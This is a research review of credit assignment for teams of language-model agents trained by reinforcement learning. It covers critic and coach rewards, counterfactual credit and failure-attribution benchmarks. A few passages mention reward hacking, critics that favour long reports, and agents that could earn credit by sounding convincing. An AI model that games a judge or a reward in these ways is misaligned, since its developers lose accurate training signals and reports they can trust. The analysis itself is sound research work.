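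The critic is GPT-4o. It reads the user's goal, the history, the screen and the proposals, explains its reasoning, and scores each proposal between 0 and 1. The software rounds each score to 0 or 1, so each agent gets one binary score per round. The critic doesn't see the action's effect or whether the team finished the task, so a lucky result can't influence the score, and a good action in a failed episode can still earn credit. But the critic also can't detect when a plausible action didn't work.

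This is quite different from counterfactual credit. Suppose three agents propose the right tap in every round and the fourth proposes a wrong one. Removing any one agent would not change the vote, so every agent's difference reward is 0. The critic gives the first three agents 1 and the fourth 0. An agent that makes the right proposal and is outvoted also gets 1, even though the phone did something else. The table measures whether each agent made a good proposal, which is a reasonable thing to train, but not how much the agent changed the result.

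He and colleagues don't use the zeros and ones directly as rewards. For each approved proposal, another language-model agent writes an alternative for the same situation, under instructions to play a "very clumsy agent" that only gives incorrect answers. The two actions form a preference pair. The agents learn from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−ln S( β [ ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)) − ln(π(a⁻) / π_ref(a⁻)) ] )

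Here a is the approved action, a⁻ is the clumsy one, π_ref is the policy before this training, β is a constant, and S is the same function LCA uses to turn a score difference into a probability. The loss falls when the agent favours a over a⁻ more strongly than it did before training.

This arrangement limits the damage from a mistaken verdict. If the critic approves a mediocre action, the agent learns only to prefer it to something worse. If the critic rejects a good action, no pair is made, so the agent isn't discouraged from trying it again. With ordinary judged credit, either mistake could push the policy in the wrong direction. The protection fails if the critic approves a harmful action and the clumsy agent happens to write a better one. The agents also learn nothing from their rejected proposals, and they may not learn much from comparing a decent action with a deliberately silly one.

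He and colleagues tested several versions on AndroidWorld, the 116 phone tasks used for training, and on MobileMiniWoB++, 92 simpler tasks that the agents had not trained on.

| Version, with four agents | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|
| Before team training | 21.4% | 53.2% |
| Critic's rewards, but imitating approved actions instead of using pairs | 23.2% | 54.8% |
| Preference training on whole episodes, without the critic's credit | 25.0% | 56.4% |
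| Full method | 29.3% | 61.2% |

The critic's credit is associated with a gain of 4.3 points on AndroidWorld and 4.8 on MobileMiniWoB++. That is about five extra tasks on the first and four or five on the second, and He and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. The second row is surprising, because the agents did worse with the critic's rewards and no pairs than with pairs and no critic's credit. The pairs may matter as much as the verdicts. (The paper describes the imitation run in two slightly different ways, so this comparison is not entirely secure.)

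The ablation also removes both individual credit and feedback on individual steps, because it uses preference training on whole episodes, so the 4.3 points could come from either change. A better control would have the critic judge only the action that the phone carried out and give all four agents the same verdict.

Because the critic doesn't depend on the task's own reward, developers can move it to a new environment. He and colleagues continued the training on websites, without human annotations. The share of correct steps rose from 16.2% to 30.7% on the test tasks of Mind2Web, the benchmark they trained on, which include websites that are not in its training set. On AutoWebBench, which they used only for testing, it rose from 17.7% to 34.7%. These results show that the whole procedure transfers, though much of the gain may come simply from practice on web pages.

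### A coach for every action

In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) trained agents with different jobs and separate weights. In their mathematics team, a problem solver drafts a solution, a code executor can check it with Python, and a verifier gives the final answer. In their data-science team, the agents pass files to each other: a data engineer prepares the data, a modeler trains a predictive model, and an analyst uses it to make predictions.

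Their method, MAPPA, uses a critic called a coach. For each action, the coach receives the agent's role, its input, what it wrote, and any tool output, including error messages. The coach returns a process reward from 0 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues found that scores out of ten worked better than decimals, perhaps because such ratings are common in language models' training text. The coach gets the correct answer, or measures of prediction quality, only when it scores the last agent's final action.

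Because the coach is given what each agent saw, it can in principle tell a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad information. But it scores each action separately, so its scores for different agents may not be consistent with each other. LLM-MCA's critic instead fills in a table for the whole team.

The paper's main example of credit assignment involves a missing file. The analyst tries to load the prepared test data and gets an error because the data engineer never saved the file. The coach should give a low score to the data engineer, not to the analyst, who correctly reported the problem.

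The example shows what credit assignment should do, but it is weak evidence that the coach can work out who is at fault, because the coach's prompt already contains the answer. Under the prompt's rules, the data engineer is at fault if the test data is missing, and the modeler is at fault if the model file is missing. The coach only has to apply these rules. The scoring scale in the same prompt even conflicts with correct credit assignment. It assigns 2 or 3 to code that crashed because of an upstream failure, but 4 or 5 to an agent that tried but wrote code with errors. Taken literally, the scale gives the innocent analyst a lower score than an analyst who made a mistake.

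The coach's sample verdict on a data engineer agent is more impressive. The agent had listed the columns to process before it created two new ones, so its program would silently discard the new columns. The coach noticed this and gave the action 0.6, although no rule in the published parts of the prompt covers such a mistake. In another sample, a problem solver found the key idea for a geometry problem, abandoned it and got stuck. The coach gave it 0.8, largely because it had tested and corrected one of its own assumptions. That score is justified only if such habits lead to correct answers later.

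Li and colleagues chose REINFORCE++ as their learning algorithm, which compares each action with the average over the whole batch, across all problems and agents. GRPO was less suitable because it compares several attempts at the same prompt, and in a pipeline only the first agent gets the same prompt each time. The code executor may receive a nearly finished solution in one attempt and a hopeless draft in another.

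Their reason is weaker than it sounds, because a group average can still be a valid baseline when the inputs differ, provided it doesn't depend on the agent's own output. The differing inputs make the comparison noisier, but a batch-wide average is noisy too, because some problems are harder than others and some jobs earn higher scores. Li and colleagues did not test the two algorithms against each other. *s³* (2026), a method for training large teams on a shared reward, treats each team as a single unit and compares independent teams that attempted the same problem.

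### How much of the improvement could be luck?

The mathematics tests come from two American competitions, the AIME and the slightly easier AMC. Li and colleagues trained two teams based on different small models. They used 30 AIME problems and 32 AMC problems, with four attempts at each. The data-science test had six tasks and 24 attempts in all. The last column below converts the percentages into numbers of attempts.

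| Test | Model | Before | Best checkpoint | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Qwen3-4B | 49.2% | 66.7% | 21 of 120 |
| AIME | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24.2% | 29.2% | 6 of 120 |
| AMC | Qwen3-4B | 78.1% | 85.9% | 10 of 128 |
| AMC | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.9% | 78.1% | 22 of 128 |
| Data science | Qwen3-4B | 50.0% | 66.7% | 4 of 24 |

The gains are 5.0 to 17.5 percentage points on AIME, 7.8 to 17.2 on AMC and 16.7 in data science. Each comes from a single training run. Li and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint by its score on these same test problems, which they acknowledge may inflate the results.

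For data science, this selection matters a great deal. They tested the team every two steps over 84 steps, which is 42 tests. Suppose training had no effect, and every attempt always had a 50% chance of success. A single test would then give 16 or more successes out of 24 with probability 0.076. The chance that at least one of 42 independent tests does so is

1 − (1 − 0.076)^42 ≈ 0.96

So a rise from 12 to 16 is about what one would expect from picking the best of 42 tests of a team that had learned nothing. (The calculation is rough. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other and some tasks are easier than others, both of which make lucky peaks less likely.)

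A more encouraging data-science result came from regression tasks, where the team predicts a number instead of a category. The typical error in successful attempts fell from 9.8% of the range to 8.0% by the end of training. But overall success had slipped to 14 out of 24 by then, as the team drifted towards regression tasks, which the coach scored more generously.

The same calculation supports the largest mathematics gains. Testing every four steps over a 106-step run gives about 26 tests. Without learning, a peak 21 successes above the starting level would occur in fewer than one run in a hundred, so the Qwen3-4B team did get better at AIME problems. A peak 6 successes above the start, like the smaller model's, would occur in most runs even without learning.

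It is less clear what the Qwen3-4B team learned. Each agent could write only about 4,000 tokens, including its private reasoning, and the software cut off anything longer. During training, all three agents' responses became shorter and the code executor used its tools more often. The coach's instructions include staying within the limit. Some of the gain may therefore come from finishing within the limit. A plain team reward would also encourage this, since a verifier that gets cut off gives no answer.

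### The run that nobody made

Li and colleagues compared MAPPA only with the same team before training. They did not train the same agents on a team reward alone, or on a single coach score shared by all three. Their results therefore show that a team can improve at mathematics under a coach, but not whether individual credit contributed. Zhang likewise takes the results as support for the method under one evaluator and set of experiments, not as proof that scoring every action is better in general.

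The missing baseline might have been strong. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained organisations of one chief executive agent and up to eight specialists on episodes that could last more than five hours. All the agents shared one 120-billion-parameter model. Every token from every agent got the same advantage, calculated from the collective reward, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. This looks like the worst case for a shared reward, with many agents, very long episodes and few results to learn from.

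The average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training still rose from 46.3% to 51.8% in 200 training steps. The agents did not all become idle either. The share of episodes in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and more specialists took on leading roles in software projects. *s³* uses the same approach and assigns the same team advantage to messages, tool use and private reasoning.

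Avalon-M1 rules out the simple argument that long episodes with many language-model agents make individual credit necessary, but it doesn't show that critics are useless. Zarov and colleagues did not compare their method with a critic, so a critic might have reached 51.8% sooner or gone beyond it. They also used large batches and 147 training environments, and a research group with a smaller budget may not be able to average out the noise in the same way. Their method is now an obvious baseline for anyone who proposes a critic for a team of language-model agents.

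### More scores for the same episode

Li and colleagues say that MAPPA dramatically improves sample efficiency because the number of training signals grows with the number of actions. In each episode, the mathematics team receives one team reward but three to nine coach scores. The number of scores doesn't measure how quickly the team learns. If the coach copied the final result into every score, there would be just as many scores, but the agents would learn no more than they would from the team reward.

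There is still good reason to expect a coach to help somewhat. When every attempt at a problem fails, the team rewards are all the same and GRPO gets no training signal from that problem, but a coach can still give the better attempts higher scores. This should help most on hard problems, such as AIME problems for the smaller model, where about three quarters of attempts failed before training. However, MAPPA's measured gain was smallest there. A direct test would train the same team with each kind of reward and plot its success against the number of episodes, but nobody has done this for MAPPA.

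The appendix does make it possible to estimate what the extra scores cost. Each training step used 32 problems with two attempts at each, so 106 steps come to

106 × 32 × 2 = 6,784 episodes

At three to nine coach calls per episode, the whole run makes about 20,000 to 61,000 calls. Li and colleagues give a total of only 3,000 to 10,000 per run, which matches a single pass through the 512 training problems (1,024 episodes). Their cost estimate of $50 to $150 fits the larger count better. With 3,000 to 10,000 calls, it would be about 1.5 cents per call, which would buy 200,000 input tokens at the prices they list, far more than the coach reads. With the larger count, it is about a quarter of a cent per call.

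Either way, the coach costs little money, but it slows training. Each call adds two to five seconds, and although many calls run in parallel, Li and colleagues name them as the main bottleneck in a run of 8 to 12 hours on eight high-end processors. These figures are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, inexpensive model. The data-science team needed a stronger coach, which the main text gives as Gemini 2.5 Pro and the appendix as Gemini 3 Pro. Li and colleagues expect weaker models to work as coaches too, with noisier scores, because judging an action afterwards is easier than choosing it, but they did not test this.

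### Teammates as critics

A separate critic is not strictly necessary, because the agents can judge one another. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, trained four agents in this way without any reward from outside. For each question, a randomly chosen agent proposes a solution, another random choice reviews it, and a third assigns a score τ of 1, 2 or 3. A 3 means that the solution is correct and the review was unhelpful or wrong, and a 1 means that the review found a fatal mistake. The rewards are

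solver: (τ − 1) / 2  reviewer: (3 − τ) / 2

They always add up to 1, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. A score of 2 gives each of them 1/2.

The opposition encourages reviewers to look for mistakes instead of just agreeing. But a reviewer gets 0 whether it correctly approves a solution or invents a mistake and fails to convince the scorer. The scorer gets 0 if the software can read its answer and −1 if it can't, so it isn't rewarded for scoring correctly. And since every agent takes every role, the critics' standards can change during training, while a separate critic such as GPT-4o stays fixed.

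Xue and colleagues report that the trained agents beat untrained ones by up to 2.20 points when working alone and by up to 19.80 in one of the team arrangements. According to their ablations, this way of computing rewards prevents training collapse and reward hacking. The gains for agents working alone are small compared with the variation among the other methods they tested. For example, TTRL, which treats the majority's answer as correct, gained 3.4 points on a programming test even though it had only dummy rewards for its programming exercises. Practice on mathematics may have carried over, or the difference may be chance.

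### Credit that stays in words

In *LangMARL*, each agent's policy is a set of written instructions and examples for a language model whose weights do not change. After an episode, the critic reads the whole log and describes how each agent's actions helped or hurt the result. Three more language-model calls turn this feedback into suggested changes to the agent's instructions, merge the suggestions from several episodes, and rewrite the instructions. After five rounds, *LangMARL* scored 73.2% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 70.1% for Reflexion, the best earlier method in the comparison. On the Forced Coordination kitchen, its average reward was 148.9, compared with 138.5 for Reflexion. Replacing the individual feedback with a shared reward, a comparison missing from MAPPA, made learning slower and less stable, although the results appear only as learning curves.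 The method still struggles with tasks that take hundreds of steps. *MASkills* (2026) makes the written credit more specific by judging each skill an agent used against what would have happened without it. The critic also comments separately on anything the skills don't explain, and the system can create a new skill after a failure that no existing skill accounts for.

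## Is judged credit better than credit calculated without a judge?

Training software can also calculate an agent's credit from rewards alone, by comparing the team's actual result with what it would have been without the agent or its action. Calculated credit can come with a mathematical guarantee that judged credit lacks, but it usually takes extra runs, and its measured gains have mostly been small. In the closest comparison so far, neither kind did clearly better than the other, or than a plain shared reward.

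### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

Ben-Gal and Tong start from the average update that an agent receives when the algorithm subtracts a baseline B from the team reward R:

E[(R − B) ∇ log π(a)] = E[R ∇ log π(a)] − E[B ∇ log π(a)]

Here a is the agent's own output. The first term on the right is the direction that raises the expected team reward. If B does not depend on a, the second term is the average of B times the average of ∇ log π(a), and the latter is always zero:

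Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇ 1 = 0

An equal push on every output cancels out because the probabilities always add up to 1. B can therefore depend on the task, on teammates' outputs or on chance, and can even be a terrible estimate, without changing the average update.

If such credit doesn't change the average update, it can help only by reducing the noise around it. In the planner and coder example, suppose each is right half the time. If the coder's credit is the shared reward minus 1/4, right code earns +3/4 after a right plan and −1/4 after a wrong one. Now let the coder's baseline be the team's chance of success given the plan, which is 1/2 for a right plan and 0 for a wrong one. Right code then earns +1/2 after a right plan and 0 after a wrong one. Under both rules right code averages +1/4 and wrong code −1/4, but the variance around those averages falls from 1/8 to 1/16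 because the second baseline accounts for whether the plan was right.

### Rewarding only the winner

In some teams, several agents answer the same question and a program called a router picks one answer to submit. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that rewarding only the agent whose answer was picked, a rule called "winner-take-all", generally trains agents in the wrong direction.

Suppose the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. If both answers are right, the team would succeed without agent 1, so agent 1 contributes nothing, yet it receives an average reward of 0.8. If only agent 2 is right, agent 1's presence cuts the team's chance of success from 1 to 0.2, so its contribution is −0.8, yet it receives 0. In both cases, agent 1's reward exceeds its contribution by 0.8, which is the reward agent 2 loses because agent 1 is a candidate. Each agent therefore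 learns to maximise its own reward, including any it takes from a teammate.

The bias disappears if the router's choice doesn't depend on what the agents write. Otherwise it can do harm. Winner-take-all ended up worse than the shared reward in all eight small systems where Ben-Gal and Tong could calculate the updates exactly. A critic that credits whichever agent's work ended up in the final answer would have the same bias.

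### Nine agents and a random draw

Ben-Gal and Tong then trained small Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They tested a removal credit, which is the team reward minus an estimate of what the router would have earned without the agent. The estimate needs no extra answers, because the other agents have already written theirs. But only the submitted answer is graded, so the estimate must divide by the router's probability of picking each agent. As the router learns to favour one agent, some of these probabilities become tiny and the estimate becomes very noisy. Early in training, the average squared update was 1.9 times as large as under the shared reward, and later it was 15.4 times as large. The exact contribution, which they found by grading every answer, had 0.37 times the noise.

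A version without the division reduced the noise to 0.73 times that of the shared reward but did not improve training. In teams of three, over seven runs, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with this credit and by 4.6 with the shared reward. All four predictions about training failed.

Because the shared reward gets noisier as teams grow, a test with predictions registered in advance used teams of nine agents. Each team contained copies of the same agent that saw the same questions, the same submitted answers and the same rewards, and differed only in the credit they learned from. The router picked at random, which keeps the division harmless. The copy with removal credit beat the copy with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). At the highest of the test's three learning rates, 4 of 10 shared-reward copies collapsed, and none of the removal-credit copies did. When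 each used its best learning rate, removal credit gained 5.5 points more than the shared reward (95% interval 0.1 to 20.0).

This is good evidence that removing teammates' luck speeds up learning when there is a lot of it. It is weaker evidence about teamwork, because a random draw among nine separate answers involves no cooperation. Removal credit also wasn't clearly better than winner-take-all (21 of 30, p = 0.071), which has no bias under a random router. The noise results also depend on the learning algorithm. With GRPO's usual rescaling, the version that had reduced the noise to 0.73 increased it to 1.92.

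### Why a judge gets no such guarantee

A critic's score c(a) depends on the agent's output. For a fixed critic, the average update is then

E[c(a) ∇ log π(a)] = ∇ E[c(a)]

which is the direction that raises the expected score. It matches the direction that raises the team reward only if the agent's output has no systematic effect on the gap between the two. Random errors by the critic satisfy this condition. A preference for long reports does not.

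The condition also suggests a safer use of a language model. The model could predict the team's success from everything except the agent's own output, and the software could subtract that prediction from the actual reward. Ben-Gal and Tong's proof covers any such predictor, accurate or not, so bad predictions would add noise without changing the average direction of the policy update. In a pipeline, though, the prediction would also have to exclude every later message that reacts to the agent's output. For the planner, that leaves little more than the task description to predict from.

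Judged credit may still work better in practice, even without a guarantee. The shared reward gives the right learning signal on average, but a team may run out of episodes before the noise averages out. A slightly biased critic with little noise could improve the team more in the same number of episodes. Experiments are needed to tell whether the critic's bias or the shared reward's noise hurts learning more.

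### Running the team without one agent

CCPO, from *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trains a Thinker that writes out some reasoning and a Solver that reads it and gives the answer. To credit the Thinker, the Solver also answers the problem alone:

Thinker's credit = R(together) − R(Solver alone)

The software then rescales the result. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver instead receives a blend of the joint and solo rewards, with more weight on the joint reward when the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

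There is reason to expect little from this comparison, because GRPO already subtracts the average reward over its attempts at each problem (four here). Each solo answer is drawn independently of the reasoning it is compared with, so subtracting its reward can't help to tell good reasoning from bad. If the pair and the lone Solver are each right half the time, the subtraction doubles the variance of the Thinker's credit before rescaling, from 1/4 to 1/2. The solo answers do show which problems the Thinker tends to help with, but GRPO's subtraction removes that information. CCPO's supporting theorem compares it with a shared reward that has no baseline, whereas GRPO has one.

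*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) describes a possible remedy, developed for agents that work alone. It uses the same later random events in the real run and the comparison run, so that luck common to both can cancel out.

With GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four base models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems out of 500. Across all the test sets, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons and worse in 5. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, the difference ranged from +15 to −12.5 points. Each result comes from a single run, and the comparisons do not account for CCPO's extra computation. There may also have been little credit to assign to the Thinker, since removing it at test time lowered the MATH500 score by only 1.4 to 4.6 points in three of the trained teams.

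*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a similar subtraction in SHARP, a method for a planner that hands out search and coding jobs to workers. All of them share one model. The reward for each agent is

0.9 × team result + 0.9 × marginal credit + 0.1 × share of valid tool calls

In SHARP, a worker's marginal credit is the team's result minus the result when the software hides that worker's contribution. The planner gets a multiple of its workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. The worker's credit is a difference reward, although SHARP takes its name from the Shapley value. If two workers find the same decisive fact, each receives 0, whereas Shapley values would give each half the credit.

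SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, a similar team trained on a shared reward. The gain was 3.76 points on MuSiQue, the only benchmark with training questions, and 0.19 on FRAMES. SHARP's headline improvement of 14.05% is relative to an average of several multi-agent baselines, including an untrained one. On MuSiQue, MATPO scored 47.00, SHARP with credit for only the planner scored 47.60, SHARP with credit for only the workers scored 48.00, and the full method scored 50.76.

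After training, 12.96% of worker calls helped the result and 4.40% harmed it. For the other 83%, hiding the worker did not change the result, so its marginal credit was zero. Some of those workers had presumably done careful work, but the planner already had the information or never used it. A judge could credit that work, which is useful if good work improves results on other tasks and harmful if the credit encourages redundant calls.

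### Self-scores against reruns

The paper that introduced CCPO also introduced SEPO, in which the agents judge themselves and each other. This makes it the closest head-to-head comparison of calculated and judged credit in a team. A checker first marks the final answer as R = +1 or −1. The Thinker and the Solver then each choose a score for themselves and one for their partner from a fixed list of levels. The software combines these scores into each agent's share of the total and subtracts that agent's average share over the attempts at the same problem. The result is the agent's bonus:

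after a right answer: reward = 1 + 0.2 × bonus
after a wrong answer: reward = −1 − 0.2 × bonus

A larger share therefore means more credit after a success and more blame after a failure.

The constraints are meant to limit the damage from bad or self-serving scores. Scores must come from a fixed list, which rules out extreme values, and each agent receives only a share, so giving everyone high marks has no effect. The bonus lies between −1 and 1 and is multiplied by 0.2, so it can't outweigh the checked answer. A right answer always earns at least 0.8, and a wrong one at most −0.8.

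These limits apply to the rewards, but not necessarily to the updates. GSPO, the learning algorithm in this comparison, normally divides by the spread of rewards within each group of attempts, as GRPO does. Suppose all four attempts are right and an agent's bonuses are 0.1, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.1. The rewards differ by at most 0.04, but after the division the largest advantage is above 1, as big as a typical advantage for a right answer among wrong ones. The agents' opinions determine the whole update. A team that solves 87% of its problems, like the stronger ones here, would get all four attempts right on more than half of them.

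The table shows the average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Base models | Shared reward | CCPO | SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B for both agents | 33.9 | 34.2 | 32.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B for both agents | 60.1 | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| One of each | 58.0 | 60.4 | 59.5 |

CCPO did better than SEPO on six of the 15 individual results, SEPO did better on six, and they tied on three. The average scores across all results were 50.7 for the shared reward, 51.4 for CCPO and 50.9 for SEPO. With one training run per entry, differences this small are weak evidence that any of the methods is better. The comparison is also weak evidence about strong critics, because the judges were the small models being trained, and a larger outside model might have judged better.

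### A judge points, fresh runs measure

A method can also use a language model to suggest where the decisive action might be, then measure that action's value. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) does this with PROVER, which trains single agents on online shopping, search questions and household tasks in a text game.

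1. Propose. A judge compares a successful attempt with failed attempts at the same task, and picks up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference.
2. Verify. The software restores the situation just before those turns and just after them. From each point, the current policy finishes the task eight times.
3. Credit. The success rate after the turns minus the rate before them is the estimated value, Δ. If Δ is positive, the software adds it to the advantage of every token in those turns. If not, the attempt keeps its ordinary GRPO advantage.

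The comparison included CriticSearch, which has a language model label individual actions as good or bad and uses those labels directly as credit. Both methods used the same judge, GPT-5.4 mini. The scores below are averages over the three kinds of task.

| Training method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with the same number of extra runs | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| CriticSearch | 54.3 | 62.3 |
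| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

PROVER beat direct judging in five of six settings. It also beat GRPO with extra runs, so its advantage did not come only from collecting more experience. The judge's picks mattered too, since the larger model averaged only 59.7, about the same as GRPO, when turns were chosen at random instead. On search questions, 62.5% of the judge's picks had a positive Δ, compared with 19.5% of random ones. A method that trusted the judge outright would also have rewarded the other 37.5% of its picks.

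This is the best evidence here against using a judge's verdict directly as credit. It isn't conclusive, because the two methods also differ in how many actions they credit, and the reported spread covers repeated tests, not repeated training. A cleaner test would give a fixed bonus to the turns the judge chose, without any new runs.

The check also leaves some bias. If the chosen turns are worthless and the policy succeeds half the time from either point, eight runs from each will still give a positive Δ about 40% of the time. Because the software ignores negative values, the average bonus is about 0.1 instead of 0. Training would therefore slightly reinforce a useless habit if the judge kept picking it. Using negative values as well would remove this bias.

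The check would take more computation in a team, because every fresh run has to include all the agents from the checked decision onward. For a decision halfway through an episode, 16 half-length runs equal 8 full episodes, which would double the work for a group of 8 attempts. Checking one such decision by each of four agents would add the equivalent of 32 full episodes.

Eight runs may also be too few. In the planner and coder example, a right plan raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 1/2, so its true value is 0.25. With eight runs from each point, the standard error is 0.23, almost as large as the value. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 44 runs from each point. A team makes far more decisions than it could test this way, which is a good reason to let a judge choose which ones to check.

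### What the extra credit costs

| Method | Extra work | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| CCPO | One solo answer per attempt | About 50% more text if all answers are equally long |
| SEPO | Two scores from each agent | A few more tokens per attempt |
| SHARP | One run with hidden output per worker | Batch time rises from 684 to 1,345 seconds |
| CriticSearch | Judge labels actions in all eight attempts | Training steps 37% longer on household tasks, 134% on search |
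| PROVER | One judge search and 16 partial runs per chosen attempt | Training steps 10% longer on household tasks, 62% on search |

The figures for CCPO and SEPO are estimates based on how the methods work, and the others are measurements on different systems. Only CriticSearch and PROVER are directly comparable. Judging took longer with CriticSearch, which judges many actions, than with PROVER, which judges one short stretch and checks it. Judge fees were also 38% lower on average with PROVER. So a critic is not necessarily the cheaper option, as MAPPA's coach also showed.

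SHARP nearly doubles training time, and *Who Deserves the Reward?* doesn't show what MATPO would achieve with the same extra training. The trained team offsets some of the added computation by using about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

Calculated credit takes even more compute when conversations are longer. *The Trace Is the State* samples alternative messages at a given point and continues each one to the final reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that the compute needed for this approach grows with both the length of the log and the number of messages. Removal credit under a router is the exception, because it reuses answers the agents have already written.

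### When only a judge will do

Credit is hard to calculate by deleting an agent's output when the team can't function without that agent, as with CCPO's Solver. The software can replace the output instead. Ben-Gal and Tong define a credit that compares an agent's actual output with the average over what it might have written, which works even in a pipeline that would stop if the agent were removed. *The Trace Is the State* samples these alternatives. The inability to remove an agent is therefore a weak reason to use a judge, unless the extra runs take too much compute.

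The case for a judge is stronger when nobody can replay the episode. Zhang points out that outside services time out, web pages change and users reply unpredictably. Feeding the saved text back to a model does not recreate those conditions. A team can still learn a baseline without reruns, but that takes many episodes, while a judge with relevant knowledge can help from the first. However, as in the restarted-server example, the log may not contain enough information to tell whether an action helped or hurt, so the judge can be confidently wrong. Developers can still check the judge against real reruns on tasks that allow them.

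CCPO, SHARP and PROVER all start from a result that can be checked, either a right or wrong answer or a completed task. A market report has no such result, so a person or a model has to judge it, but that doesn't mean a judge should also divide the credit. A language model could grade the actual report and the report that the team writes without one agent, and that agent's credit would be the difference between the two grades.

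Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a framework in which Shapley values divide the team's score among the agents after a success. The score can be a grade. To estimate how the team would do without an agent, the software replays the log up to that agent's first turn and has the others write new messages from there. A judge then labels each message +1, 0 or −1, and the labels only determine how an agent's share is divided among its own messages. Yang and colleagues have not tested the framework, and exact Shapley values would take a lot of computation for large teams. A grade from a judge with poor taste in reports would still mislead all the agents, but an agent could gain credit by sounding convincing only if its presence also raised the grade.

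## How often does a language model blame the right agent?

A judge can divide credit fairly only if it can identify which agent was at fault. The most direct test of this is failure attribution, in which a model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and the step that caused the failure. On the standard benchmark, the best systems of late 2026 name the right agent in about 70% of runs and the exact step in about half.

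### The first benchmark

That benchmark, Who&When, appeared in 2025 and contains 184 logs of failed runs. The runs come from two systems built on GPT-4o, according to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026). CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced the 126 runs in the algorithm-generated set. Magentic-One, whose designers chose the agents by hand, produced the 58 in the hand-crafted set.

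Human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in every log. An error is decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue from there would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualified, the experts marked the earliest one. This definition is close to counterfactual credit, except that the experts had to imagine the corrected run.

The benchmark includes three ways of prompting a model. With the all-at-once prompt, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. With the step-by-step prompt, it reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers decisive. With binary search, it judges which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

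The original step accuracies were 25.5% on the algorithm-generated set and 8.8% on the hand-crafted set. Later in 2025, *AgenTracer* reported that the leading reasoning models still generally scored below 10%. Its small model, trained on failures with known causes, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18 points.

### Accuracy in late 2026

Newer systems reorganise the log before they judge it. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 draws a graph of the run. Each node covers one or more steps and records what the agent received and produced. An arrow runs from one node to a later one if the later node reused something faulty from the earlier one, and the arrow is labelled with the resulting error. The model then starts from a suspicious node and follows the arrows backwards. It moves the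 blame to the earlier node only if the raw log confirms that the later node's output contains the labelled error.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) concentrates on handoffs between agents. For each decision, it finds up to two earlier messages that the agent relied on and judges whether the agent used them faithfully. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. Knowing that the answer came from the program's output doesn't locate the mistake, because the output was right. In the paper's ablation, information about which agent relied on which gave mixed results by itself, while checking how agents used the earlier messages added 2.4 to 3.4 points of step accuracy.

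In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a 9-billion-parameter model for this task, along with the software around it. They mention evaluators for large-scale reinforcement learning as one use.

The table gives accuracy on Who&When in percent. The first row is the score of a rule that always names the same position in the log without reading it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports this score.

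| Method | Model | Algorithm-generated, agent | Algorithm-generated, step | Hand-crafted, agent | Hand-crafted, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | None | – | 16 | – | 12 |
| All at once | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.9 | 22.2 | 60.3 | 10.3 |
| All at once | Claude Opus 5 | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Influence graph | Claude Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |
| BLADE | Jev | 66.7 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 31.0 |
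| CHIEF, an earlier graph method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| Trained model and software | Qwen3.5-9B | 62.2 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 29.3 |

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports only pooled scores for the two sets, 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. The influence graphs score 68.9% and 47.0% when pooled the same way, so *Defa*, using the open model GLM-5.2, has the best overall result.

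Small differences in the table mean little. With only 58 hand-crafted runs, a score on them has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way, and BLADE leads on steps there by a single run. A stronger model also doesn't reliably help. CHIEF named the right agent in 72.4% of hand-crafted runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, but in only 51.7% when Bakish and colleagues ran its published code with Opus 5.

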